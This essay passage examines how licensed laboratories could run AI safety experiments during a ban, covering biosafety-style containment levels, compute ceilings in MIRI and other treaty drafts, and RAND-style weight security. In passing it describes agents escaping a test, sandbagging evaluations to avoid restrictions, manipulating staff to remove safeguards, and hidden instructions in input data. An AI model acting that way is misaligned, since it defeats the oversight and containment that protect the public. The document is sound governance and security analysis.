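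The 1976 guidelines let researchers trade physical containment against biological containment. Cloning random pieces of primate DNA required either a P4 laboratory with an EK2 bacterium, or a P3 laboratory with a bacterium that had also passed tests in animals. Weak strains are still graded lower today. The NIH text that Florida State University reproduces puts *E. coli* in the lowest risk group if it lacks part of its outer coat and carries no genes for toxins or for colonising a host.

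Asilomar is an encouraging precedent, but the problem there was easier. The graded rules replaced the moratorium within two years, and the NIH began relaxing them in 1978 as the feared hazards failed to appear. A licensed AI laboratory would work under a ban that might last for decades, and its results could well be a reason for stricter rules.

### What a weakened AI system would be

An AI counterpart to χ1776 would be a system that could do little harm even if it escaped. Designers might give it no long-term memory, so that it lost track of any plan when a session ended. They might train it on one narrow subject, or run it so slowly that a person could read each step before the next.

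Most of these handicaps would disappear if the model escaped. A weakened bacterium keeps its defects outside the laboratory because they are in its genes, but a speed limit is imposed by the laboratory's computers and ends once the weights run on faster ones. Long-term memory is usually notes that the surrounding software saves and feeds back to the model, so a thief could easily add it, and an agent that can write files may be able to make its own. Narrow training is more promising because it shapes the weights.

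Biology offers some evidence on how well narrow training works. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the model then did poorly on tasks involving human viruses. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) report this result in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, and add that some of them later trained Evo 2 on human viruses, which made it better at tasks such as predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would evade immunity. Leaving out the data therefore limited the model only as long as nobody supplied it later.

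The NIH was able to require a survival rate of one in 100 million because microbiologists can count surviving bacteria. An AI laboratory could test a weakened system by giving its weights to a team trying to restore the missing ability, then measuring how much data, money and computation the team needed. If a few hundred dollars of extra training were enough, the weakening should not lower the experiment's grade.

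Weakening an organism or an AI can also make it less useful for research. Researchers found the weakened bacterium χ1776 slow-growing and awkward to use, and a forgetful AI can't be used to study whether an agent can hide a plan for weeks. The best handicap would remove an ability that the experiment doesn't need. A study of deception could perhaps use a model that had never learned to attack computer networks, though a model that programs well may pick up much of that skill anyway.

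### Levels for models and levels for data

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made the best-known attempt to grade AI this way. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set out AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on biosafety levels. Level 1 covered systems with no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Level 2 covered the chatbots of the time, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities. Level 3 covered models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed a low level of autonomy. Anthropic left level 4 to be defined later. It promised to test models during training, at least once for every fourfold increase in effective computation, and to pause if a model reached a level before the matching safeguards were ready.

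Anthropic's 2023 policy used one number for both the model's danger and the safeguards, the same confusion that the WHO draft describes in biology. An October 2024 revision separated them, using capability thresholds for what a model could do and levels only for the safeguards it required. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its level-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, though it had not established that it did.

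In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally and separated the measures it would take by itself from those it recommended for the whole industry. It argued that one company's pause would achieve little while its competitors carried on. That argument would not apply to a laboratory whose competitors were under a ban. But the episode showed the weakness of letting one organisation write the scale, grade its own work and decide what happens when it falls short. Such an organisation can rewrite the rules, which the Army could not do when the CDC stopped its research in 2019.

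Bloomfield and colleagues propose grading data instead of models, with five Biosecurity Data Levels for information about pathogens, based on how much it might help an AI system learn dangerous biology. Level 0 includes the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. Level 1 covers general genetic and structural data on viruses that infect complex organisms. Level 2 covers traits such as the range of animals a virus can infect, and level 3 covers how human viruses spread, cause disease and resist treatment. Level 4 covers changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than their natural forms.

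At the higher levels, researchers would run their code on the data inside a secure computing environment, and only checked results could leave. The operator would block incoming internet connections and forbid the export of weights trained on the most hazardous data. Bloomfield and colleagues stress that they borrowed only the name from biosafety levels, so level-3 data has no connection with a level-3 laboratory.

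Grading data has the advantage that it can happen before anyone trains a model. But it relies on the training data determining fairly closely what the model can do. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that their scheme would need revision if models could work out dangerous traits from ordinary genetic sequences. The link between data and capability is even weaker for autonomous agents, because nobody can identify a particular set of documents that teaches a system to plan or deceive.

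### A worked example

The table below applies BMBL's method to AI experiments. It is an illustration, and no regulator uses it.

| Level | System and procedure | Working practices | Technical safeguards and site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A small or narrow model on artificial tasks | Written plan and ordinary records | Normal computer security in any office |
| 2 | A familiar general model acting as an agent in a simulated setting | A colleague approves the plan; staff review the logs | Tools that work only inside the simulation; restricted access |
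| 3 | A familiar model with real-world tools, or training that may add a dangerous goal or skill | Outside review; conditions for stopping, fixed in advance | Separate computers, monitored connections and protected weights at a licensed site |
| 4 | A system that the ban forbids elsewhere, or one whose abilities nobody can yet bound | Two people for every sensitive action; inspectors who can halt the work | Physically isolated computers at one of very few licensed sites; no export of weights |

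The stopping conditions at level 3 also come from biology. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* recommends them for automated biology laboratories, along with a central register of accidents and near misses. Both would suit AI experiments, which can run unattended overnight.

Training a tiny model to play a simple board game and then searching its weights for whatever represents its goal belongs at level 1, because the model can do nothing else and has no tools. Most versions of a ban would not require a licence for this experiment.

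Another team wants to run a widely used commercial model for a month as the accounts department of an imaginary company, to see whether it hides losses. The experiment is level 2 as long as the bank, the customers and the internet are all simulated. If the team connects the agent to real email and real payments, the experiment moves to level 3 even though the model is the same, just as the level for work with anthrax depends on the procedure.

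The hardest case to grade is a plan to train a model larger than any the ban allows, give it a hidden goal and test whether auditors can discover it. No one can know beforehand what this model will be able to do, so it must start at level 4. Reviewers could move it to level 3 if repeated tests found no abilities beyond those of familiar models. If it started at level 3 and produced an alarming result, the dangerous weights would already exist on a site unfit to hold them.

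### Where AI differs from a pathogen

Biologists usually know roughly how dangerous an organism is before they order it. Ebola has a record of outbreaks, and BMBL summarizes many known pathogens. Developers learn what a new AI model can do only during or after training, and then only in part. A test can show that a model can do something, but a model may fail a test just because the testers prompted it badly.

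Biologists handle unknown organisms by starting at a high containment level. Level 4 includes relatives of level-4 pathogens whose risk of transmission is unknown. Florida State University's *BSL-4* explains that work with such relatives may move to a lower level once there is enough data. The NIH Guidelines also do not treat an unlisted organism as harmless by default. Starting high is a good reply to the objection that AI hazards are unknowable in advance, and Anthropic did much the same with Claude Opus 4. It is less reassuring when a model is much more capable than anything before it. A new virus related to Ebola is unlikely to be far worse than Ebola, but researchers often build a larger model because they expect it to surpass earlier models.

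A pathogen also does not plan. An air filter that stops one virus particle will stop the next, but a capable agent might study its safeguards and try to persuade a technician to remove them. Agents have already escaped from a test at OpenAI. An agent might also do badly in a test on purpose if it could tell that a high score would bring tighter restrictions. The assessment that sets the level would then be wrong, a problem that does not arise with the pathogens BMBL covers. An AI laboratory would need to test its safeguards against people and other AI systems actively trying to defeat them.

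Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place, so a stocktake would find nothing missing. Microbes multiply too, but somebody has to carry a sample out of the building, and each new infection needs a host. A stolen copy of the weights does need suitable chips to run on, which gives inspectors something to look for. Software is also easier to handle in some respects, because researchers can pause a model, return it to an earlier state or repeat an experiment with an identical copy, which virologists cannot do with an infected animal.

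Starting at a high level works only if the top level is strict enough. A well-run level-4 building can contain any known virus, because every virus has to get past the same walls, filters and suits. Nobody knows whether any building could contain a superintelligence that could communicate with its staff. Labelling such an experiment "level 4" would identify the precautions in place but wouldn't show that they were enough. A better precedent for such work may be the list of experiments that the scientists at Asilomar advised their colleagues not to do in any laboratory.

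## Compute ceilings and the experiments a licence would allow

The law has to define which experiments need a licence before containment levels can set how carefully a laboratory must handle them. Most proposals for a ban use a compute ceiling to define this. A ceiling works reasonably well for experiments that build large new models, but badly for those that give existing models a long task or run them in large numbers, since these may involve no training.

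### The thresholds in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOPs and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need no approval. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOPs, and the weights of many are public, so no treaty could stop people from running them. Their draft treaty therefore lets people keep using models trained before it took effect, but caps further training of those models at 10²³ FLOPs.

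A developer planning a run in the monitored band would first give the treaty's technical body the training code, the data and an estimate of the computation. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training, and could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. This process is already a kind of licence, and much alignment research on medium-sized models could go ahead under it without an exemption from the ban.

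These limits would achieve little if people could train models in secret, so owners would also have to declare any cluster of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Chips would count as one cluster if they sit in the same place, share a fast connection or work together on a task.

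Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly by working out how long a forbidden run would take on an undeclared cluster. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in FP8, a compact number format that developers use for AI training. A well-run training job achieves about half of that peak. Sixteen chips therefore manage

16 × (2 × 10¹⁵) × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second.

At that rate, 16 chips reach 10²² FLOPs in about 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in about two years. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* calls a two-year run unprecedentedly long and suggests that somebody might detect it. The cap of 10²³ FLOPs on existing models would be easier to break, because a small group with a downloaded model could reach it on the same chips in 73 days.

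MIRI would prefer to limit what models can do, but it proposes limiting computation because a developer can estimate that before a run. Nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would need, and MIRI admits that its ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOPs is a gamble that this amount will not be enough with the methods available when the treaty begins. To leave a margin, it set the ceiling well below the computation used for the largest models of 2025, which it did not consider dangerous in the relevant sense. A run at the ceiling cost only about a million dollars at the time, so the ban would affect universities and small companies as well as the leading developers.

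### Higher ceilings and a limit on running models

Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a similar pair of limits for MAGIC in 2023. National authorities would monitor and audit runs above a "Frontier Threshold", and the law would prohibit runs above a higher "Horizon Threshold" by default. They proposed 10²⁴ FLOPs for the moratorium, the same figure that MIRI chose two years later. Developers had learned to do more with the same computation by then, so MIRI's ceiling would allow more capable systems than the same ceiling would have in 2023.

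In Chapter 8 of his essay, Aguirre sets his ceiling a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷ FLOPs. He also limits how fast a finished system may run.

| Proposal | Reporting or approval above | Prohibition above | Limit on running a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (2023) | Frontier Threshold, no figure | 10²⁴ FLOPs | None |
| Aguirre (2025) | 10²⁵ FLOPs in total, or 10¹⁸ per second | 10²⁷ FLOPs in total | 10²⁰ FLOPs per second |
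| MIRI draft (2025) | 10²² FLOPs | 10²⁴ FLOPs for new models; 10²³ for further training of old ones | No fixed figure |

No model had used 10²⁷ FLOPs when Aguirre wrote. He intends his ceiling as a backstop and would add strict legal liability for dangerous systems below it. He concedes that a ceiling is unlikely to prevent dangerous AGI unless it is quite low. He roughly estimates that the reporting level for running a model is equivalent to about 1,000 H100s, which would put the cap at about 100,000 H100s.

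The compute ceiling largely determines what a licensed laboratory would be for. Under Aguirre's ceiling, researchers could train a copy of almost any model from early 2025 without exceeding it, though they might need a licence for other reasons. Under MIRI's, they would need an exemption to train a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1.

### How a ceiling ages

A fixed compute ceiling permits more capable models every year. Scher and colleagues cite a historical estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 3⁵, or 243, over five years. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOPs would then produce a model as capable as one that needed about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOPs at the start.

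To hold capability fixed, regulators would have to cut the ceiling by the same factor, to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOPs. That is below the level at which monitoring begins in the MIRI draft, and 16 H100s could perform that much computation in three days. The limit on undeclared clusters would also have to shrink, to less than one H100 by the third year. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they think monitoring them would be undesirable even if it were possible.

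The threefold figure may be too low because it comes from data that end in 2023. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 to track how fast the smallest amount of training computation that had reached each of several levels of ability fell. The median rate was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. The post forecasts a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% range from 2 to 200. The table shows how far regulators would have to lower a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOPs to hold capability fixed at three of these rates.

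| Yearly efficiency gain | Ceiling after one year | Ceiling after two years | Time until the ceiling falls to 10²² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²³ | About 4 years |
| 16-fold | 6.3 × 10²² | 3.9 × 10²¹ | About 20 months |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10²² | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | About 14 months |

The higher rates describe catching up, or how little compute a later developer needs to match an ability that another has already reached. Catching up may be easier than advancing, because latecomers can copy methods and train on the leaders' outputs. The 60-fold figure is therefore a poor guide to how soon a small training run could produce an entirely new ability. It is more relevant to a regulator who wants to keep today's strongest abilities from becoming widely available.

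Other estimates are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a review from February 2026, quotes three, all between about threefold and fourfold a year. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, puts the gain at several-fold, possibly tenfold or more, though different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. Epoch AI also suspects that most of the gain comes from better data rather than new algorithms. If so, a ban on algorithm research alone would leave much of the progress untouched.

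The estimates differ too widely for regulators to assume that the old threefold rate still holds. They also measure progress in an industry that is free to improve its methods. A ban that also restricted research should slow that progress, perhaps a great deal. But MIRI imagined its treaty taking effect one to two years after November 2025, and the ban would not slow the progress that weakens the ceiling before then. A treaty signed now with the 2025 numbers would already be more permissive than its designers intended.

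Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could lower a ceiling immediately in an emergency, but the change would expire after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved an extension. This procedure suits gradual gains in algorithmic efficiency better than sudden ones. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, reduced the computation needed about sevenfold on its own. A lower ceiling would also come too late for models trained lawfully under the old one, since their weights would already exist.

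### More thinking in place of more training

A developer can also improve a model's performance after training by letting it work longer on each problem. Reasoning models do this by generating long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a rapid shift of compute from training to use could derail regulation based on ceilings for training compute.

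Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, tested this worry on public benchmark results. A model with a tenth of the training needed roughly 25 times more computation at inference to match a better-trained model's score. That figure is rough, and on one science test the factor was only 14, with the smaller class of model needing 1.6 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and the larger class about 111,000. In both cases, scores stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens, which limits how far extra inference can make up for less training.

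Extra thinking also helped unevenly. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open OpenAI models, one with about nine times more training than the other. The larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token on a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained at least as much as the larger on a test of customer-service tasks. The larger model's advantage tended to be greatest on hard problems. This is fairly good news for training ceilings, since the most worrying work is hard and long.

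The evidence is less reassuring about a loop in which developers have a model think at length, train a similar-sized model on its best answers, and repeat. Each new model learns to produce directly what the previous one needed long reasoning to find. Ruiloba Portilla found no direct evidence of this loop in the data, but the cost of running one set of benchmarks has been falling about 73-fold a year, so the long reasoning the loop requires is becoming cheap.

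A simple count of training FLOPs could miss some of the computation in a loop where a model writes training data for its successor. The MIRI draft defines a training run as computation that adjusts a model's weights, and writing the data adjusts no weights. A licence for this kind of experiment should count the computation that produces the data as well as the computation that uses it.

### Approved techniques and restricted research

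The MIRI draft tries to keep its ceilings effective for longer by controlling methods as well as computation. Its technical body would maintain a list of approved techniques, and training runs above 10²² FLOPs could use only those. The list could include techniques that predate the treaty. If inspectors found newer techniques in code, they would treat them as evidence of illegal research. The list covers network designs, training algorithms and ways of selecting or generating data, but not prompting, which leaves the weights unchanged.

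A whitelist could easily obstruct alignment research, because any new way of training safer models is also a new training method. Hausenloy and colleagues give the example that MAGIC's researchers might learn to get the same ability from a smaller opaque network, which would make the system easier to understand. Anyone who applied that method to the largest existing models could make them much more capable. The whitelist would not prevent researchers from testing such a method below 10²² FLOPs, but the separate rules on research might.

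Those rules restrict research that would significantly advance general AI towards superintelligence or greatly reduce the computation it needs. They also cover training spread across many small sites, and better AI chips. Work on a specific application, such as drug discovery, stays unrestricted unless it advances general abilities. A division of the technical body would class each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited. Controlled research could continue if the national government monitored it and opened it to the division's review. Governments would have to stop prohibited research and could not fund, host or teach it.

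The line between the two classes matters as much to a licensed laboratory as the numerical ceilings do. The division can move that line at a researcher's request, so a laboratory could ask for a particular project to count as controlled. But the draft doesn't list which activities belong in each class or provide a test for deciding.

Another version of the treaty, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restricts more research. Its *Article VIII* restricts any improvement to the methods behind leading models that would make them more capable or more efficient to develop, deploy or use. It also restricts all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. Under this wording, a better way of supervising an agent might need permission just because it made the agent more useful.

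Scher acknowledged, in reply to a reader, that the team does not yet have good answers about the details of its research article. Critics have suggested clearer tests. Regulators could require developers to declare one specific task, such as predicting how proteins interact, and reject tasks as broad as predicting text. They could also forbid any system that works well when other researchers copy it into a different field, or demand proof that a system fails without knowledge specific to its subject. These tests would help keep narrow research unrestricted. They would be less useful inside a licensed laboratory, where a general agent fails all of them by design and the regulator still has to decide which experiments to allow.

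The same critics worry that the committee drawing the boundary would face constant pressure to permit more, and could loosen its definitions while appearing to keep a firm rule. MIRI's governance team has since published work on inference, secret training and chip monitoring, but its list of posts up to September 2026 includes none devoted to the research article.

### Sorting the experiments

The table applies the MIRI draft to six kinds of experiment. A ban on all general autonomous agents would be stricter, requiring a licence for most of the agent experiments whatever their size. The last column is a suggestion for what a licence should limit, since no regulator has written such a licence.

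| Experiment | Status under the MIRI draft | What a licence should limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the internals of an existing model | Mostly free | Access to the weights |
| Training a small model with a deliberate flaw | Free below 10²² FLOPs | Training, and later use of the model |
| Giving an agent a long task | No ceiling applies | Inference: duration, computation and tools |
| Running a large group of agents | No ceiling applies | Inference: number of copies and contact between them |
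| Further training for autonomy | Capped at 10²³ FLOPs for older models, with approval above 10²² | Training and inference |
| Using AI to improve AI | Mostly restricted research | Training and inference, with human approval of each new model |

Researchers who study a model's internals run it on chosen inputs and record what happens inside the network. They may also train a smaller network to help interpret the model, which counts as training but leaves the model itself unchanged. Most of this work needs no licensed laboratory if the model is already public. A laboratory becomes useful when the model is too dangerous for anyone else to hold, and the main concern is then theft of the weights.

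Training a model with a deliberate flaw, such as a habit of lying about its work, usually takes little computation. A common approximation, which Ruiloba Portilla also uses, multiplies the number of weights by the number of training tokens and then by six. Training an existing model with 7 billion weights on 10 million tokens of bad examples would take

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs.

That is less than 1/20,000 of the MIRI draft's monitoring level, but a ban could still cover the experiment on other grounds. Aguirre suggests forbidding kinds of AI that are dangerous in themselves, including deliberately deceptive systems and systems designed to escape. Researchers would then need a licence for the flawed models they learn most from, however small. An exception for weak models without outside tools would avoid sending this work to a high-security site unnecessarily.

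Training ceilings fail most clearly for long agent tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about findings from METR, which evaluates AI systems, reports that the length of task AI agents can complete, measured by how long a person would need, has doubled about every 3.5 months since 2024, compared with an earlier estimate of seven months. An experiment on whether an agent keeps to its instructions over several weeks may involve no training at all. Producing a token takes roughly two operations for each weight the model uses, and the larger of the two OpenAI models uses about 5 billion weights at a time. At 100 tokens a second, an agent running on it for a month would use about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, nearly 4,000 times less than a training run that triggers monitoring.

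A cap on total inference would catch such a run only if it were so low that it also caught a great deal of harmless work. Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, separates two reasons why agents now use more computation. They may think harder about the same problem, or they may take on larger jobs. An agent that reviews a million harmless documents uses a lot of computation because the job is large. A licence should therefore limit running time and tools as well as FLOPs.

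Groups of agents raise a different problem, because agents that behave well alone may misbehave together. For example, an agent that rarely cheats by itself might cheat more often after seeing a teammate get away with it. Researchers who test one agent at a time could miss this effect, which is a good argument for allowing experiments on large groups during a ban.

No ceiling in these proposals would reliably cover an experiment of this kind. If 20,000 agents ran at once on the larger OpenAI model, each at 100 tokens a second, they would use about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs per second. That is 1/50 of Aguirre's reporting level and 1/5,000 of his cap. Leading models are larger, but the same number of agents on a model using 20 times as many weights per token would still fall below the reporting level. A licence would have to state how many copies may run together, which may communicate and whether they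 may start new copies.

Further training for autonomy is closer to what a ban is meant to stop. Developers typically let a model attempt long tasks and reward it when it succeeds, a method called reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress sped up on three of four measures at about the time developers began using more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Because these changes happened together, it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The MIRI draft's cap of 10²³ FLOPs would limit this training for older models, but a licence would also have to add up successive runs on the same model, or a team could exceed the cap by splitting the training into several runs.

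How much that cap achieves depends on how much additional reinforcement learning improves a model, which is disputed. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that it takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the benefit of 100 times more inference. If Ord is right, the cap would limit the gains from this training quite well, and limits on inference would matter more. Epoch AI replies that the data on reinforcement learning are thin. A cautious regulator would limit both reinforcement learning and inference, and would treat the trained agent as a new system before anyone gave it tools.

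The riskiest experiments would let AI improve AI. An agent might propose a better training method, test it on small models and use the result to build its own successor. A training ceiling would slow this process but not reliably stop it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that the process could plausibly keep accelerating even with a fixed supply of chips. Limited computing power restricts how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation may take months, but more efficient methods make both the experiments and the training runs faster.

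Scher and colleagues accept that their framework doesn't deal well with the use of existing models for AI research. They wrote in 2025 that it was not obvious that existing models could do much to advance superintelligence through inference alone. If models could automate AI research, regulators would have to control their use as well as their training, and Scher and colleagues think monitoring that use might be impossible. Inspectors can detect the training of a new model more easily than they can detect someone using an old one for forbidden research.

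A licensed laboratory could still measure this ability without creating a stronger system. Researchers could ask an agent to rediscover an improvement that is already public, using small models and a fixed amount of computation, and compare its progress with that of human engineers. The agent would need a version of the problem that was not in its training data, which might be hard to create. If the agent found something better than the known answer, the laboratory would have produced the kind of knowledge the ban exists to prevent, and staff could remember it when they left. The licence should require the experiment to stop then, before anyone applies the method to a larger model.

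## Isolating the site and the system under study

A licence can set limits on an experiment, but the building and its computers have to enforce them. They can fail in three ways. Outsiders may steal the model weights by hacking or breaking in. An insider may carry the weights out or help someone else take them. Or the system under study may escape through its own actions. A safeguard against one of these failures may be useless against another. For example, disconnecting the laboratory from the internet won't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a storage drive.

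Hausenloy and colleagues list the basic measures for MAGIC. The site would be in a neutral host country and have patrols, cameras and biometric locks. Its computers would use specialised encrypted hardware and have no connection to outside networks. Scientists would work in separate compartments, and somebody would vet their research before they shared it, even with colleagues from member states.

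Two later works add the detail that this list lacks. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), grades defences against the theft of weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), contains draft requirements for the highest of RAND's grades, written with help from security engineers at the leading AI companies. The draft is meant for companies, but most of it would also suit a licensed laboratory.

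### The host country, the building and the power supply

Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore as the host because it has technical expertise, a stable government and good relations with both the United States and China. The choice of host matters because locks offer little protection against a government that commands the local police and army. RAND's list of 38 ways to steal model weights includes armed break-in and military takeover. RAND also warns that weights are much harder to secure in a country whose intelligence services have used state power against organisations on their own soil. A small neutral host would probably have less use for a stolen model than a great power would, but it would also be less able to defend the site against one.

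The researchers may have to live near the site. Hausenloy and colleagues think moving them there is unnecessary, since AI research can be done remotely, but a remote login connects the site to the outside, which conflicts with their own rule on networks. Thiergart and colleagues would allow a remote office if it met the same physical standard as the main site and its link passed through two encryption devices from different suppliers, but they are unsure whether even this would keep out a capable state. For experiments at the highest containment level, avoiding that risk seems worth the inconvenience of travel.

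For the building, Thiergart and colleagues adapt the US government's rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous shell, with no windows unless a safety code requires them. People enter through two interlocking doors that stop anyone from slipping in behind them, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. Staff can't bring in phones or other wireless devices. Shielding blocks the faint radio signals that computers give off, and equipment on the power supply prevents spies from working out what the computers are doing from their electricity use.

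An outside body should decide whether a licensed laboratory is secure enough, rather than the company's own security chief, as the draft allows. The draft's rule is reasonable when a company is mainly protecting its own property, but other countries also depend on the security of a licensed laboratory.

Shutting down a single laboratory is easier than the worldwide halt that Miotti and Wasil planned for emergencies. A manual switch could cut all power, including power from batteries and backup generators. The switch should be independent of the laboratory's computer network, so that no program can disable it.

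Cutting the power stops a system but leaves its weights on the drives. If the laboratory encrypts the weights and keeps the only key in one protected device, destroying the key makes the weights unreadable. RAND's highest security level already forbids any back-up method of recovering keys. This safeguard would work only if staff were willing to lose months of research over an alarm that might be false. Regular drills would be a good test of whether they are.

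Companies have more reason than a licensed laboratory to hesitate before shutting down. Thiergart and colleagues list availability as a goal of their standard, meaning that the system keeps working when its owners need it. A licensed laboratory has no customers, so it could shut down at the first sign of trouble.

### Networks, chips and the way out

Thiergart and colleagues propose an air-gapped network, which has no connection to any outside network. It would contain smaller isolated networks called Weight Enclaves, each within a single building. Any work that needs direct access to the weights, such as training a model or examining its internals, would happen in an enclave. An enclave would be allowed to run only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed.

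The draft forbids interactive programming inside an enclave. This would burden alignment researchers, who often want to change a few lines of code, look at the result and change them again when studying a model's internals. A laboratory could reduce the delay by approving a flexible set of research tools in advance, but tools that can do more are harder to check.

The AI chips need protection too. In the draft, data reach the chip in encrypted form, and only the chip can decrypt them, so an intruder who controls the rest of the computer cannot read the weights. Chips on the market fall short of this. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely partly on the computer's main processor to protect their memory, and chipmakers generally don't promise that these protections will survive a physical attack. New security features take years to develop, so the founders of a laboratory would have to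 approach manufacturers long before it opened.

The most useful idea in the draft for a licensed laboratory is a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. A model's weights are much larger than the text it writes, so a low enough limit can let the text out while making it impractically slow to copy the weights, even if nobody notices the attempt.

Suppose a model has a trillion weights, each taking up one byte, and an agent running on it writes 100 tokens a second at about four bytes each. If the laboratory set the limit at exactly the rate needed to export everything the agent writes, sending out the weights would take

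10¹² ÷ (100 × 4) = 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds,

or about 79 years. Now suppose the laboratory studies 20,000 agents at once and wants to export everything they write. The limit must be 20,000 times higher, and the weights could leave in about 35 hours. Researchers would therefore have to analyse large experiments inside the enclave and export only summaries. A thief could also compress the weights, so the limit should leave a wide margin.

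RAND's experts disagreed strongly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought them ineffective and a serious obstacle to legitimate work. The concern about obstructing work is weaker here, since a laboratory that serves no customers has much less to send out.

Limiting how much data can leave doesn't stop small but dangerous outputs, such as a few lines of malicious code or a message meant to manipulate its reader. A new training method can also be short, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that some methods can leak in a brief conversation. A person therefore has to review whatever leaves. RAND would enforce a delay at its fourth level to give reviewers time.

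Incoming data also need checking, because somebody could hide instructions to the model in a document or a training set. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a separate area for screening. They concede that no current method reliably detects a sophisticated attack of this kind.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and defined five security levels (SLs) by the attackers a system can probably stop. Containment levels are based on how hazardous the experiment is. A dangerous experiment may well need a high security level, but the two levels need not match.

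| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, logs of access | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them | 2 |
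| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on output, isolated storage | 4 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, strict limits on suppliers | 8 |

RAND's security levels do not cover insiders until SL3, though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. Even at the higher levels, RAND's experts could not agree on how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought security was impossible unless access was limited to a few dozen people or fewer, while others considered that limit unnecessary or unworkable. Background checks help, but a laboratory has to assume that they will sometimes fail, so Thiergart and colleagues require two people to approve any critical operation on the weights.

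Thiergart and colleagues describe the attack assumed at SL5 as an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, spending several years and up to $1 billion, and using infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. RAND says only that SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations.

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Its experts also disagreed about what the top two levels require. Their views ranged from thinking the SL3 measures would stop anyone to thinking no defence would significantly hinder the best-resourced states. The published list of measures for SL5 is therefore an informed compromise, and no attack of the kind it is meant to stop has publicly tested it.

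A licensed laboratory that only does research has a clear advantage over a company because it could keep every copy of the weights off the internet from the start. RAND found that models customers use over the internet were the hardest to protect, and it exempted them from its requirement for complete isolation.

### How far away SL5 is

*Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, reports that AI companies do not say publicly which security level they have reached, and that some model weights were still on researchers' own laptops. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Their first draft covers only the measures that take years to prepare, such as new buildings and chips. If a treaty came into force tomorrow, its parties could not assume that an SL5 site would be ready to use.

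Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and specialists what would do most to protect AI. They report that companies and governments have not yet adopted systematic security practices that they can sustain. A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked highest for importance, which suggests that the specialists did not expect technical defences to be enough. Some of the authors work for companies that sell AI security, though not deterrence, and could profit from their recommendations. They disclose this conflict, and RAND asked independent reviewers to examine it.

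It is unclear how much SL5 would cost. RAND says only that cost and effort rise significantly from one level to the next, and Gekker and colleagues want governments to pay for protections that companies cannot justify commercially. SL5 would also slow the work, because the draft standard forbids direct network links between enclaves. A laboratory could not easily train one model across several sites and would have to put most of its chips in one building.

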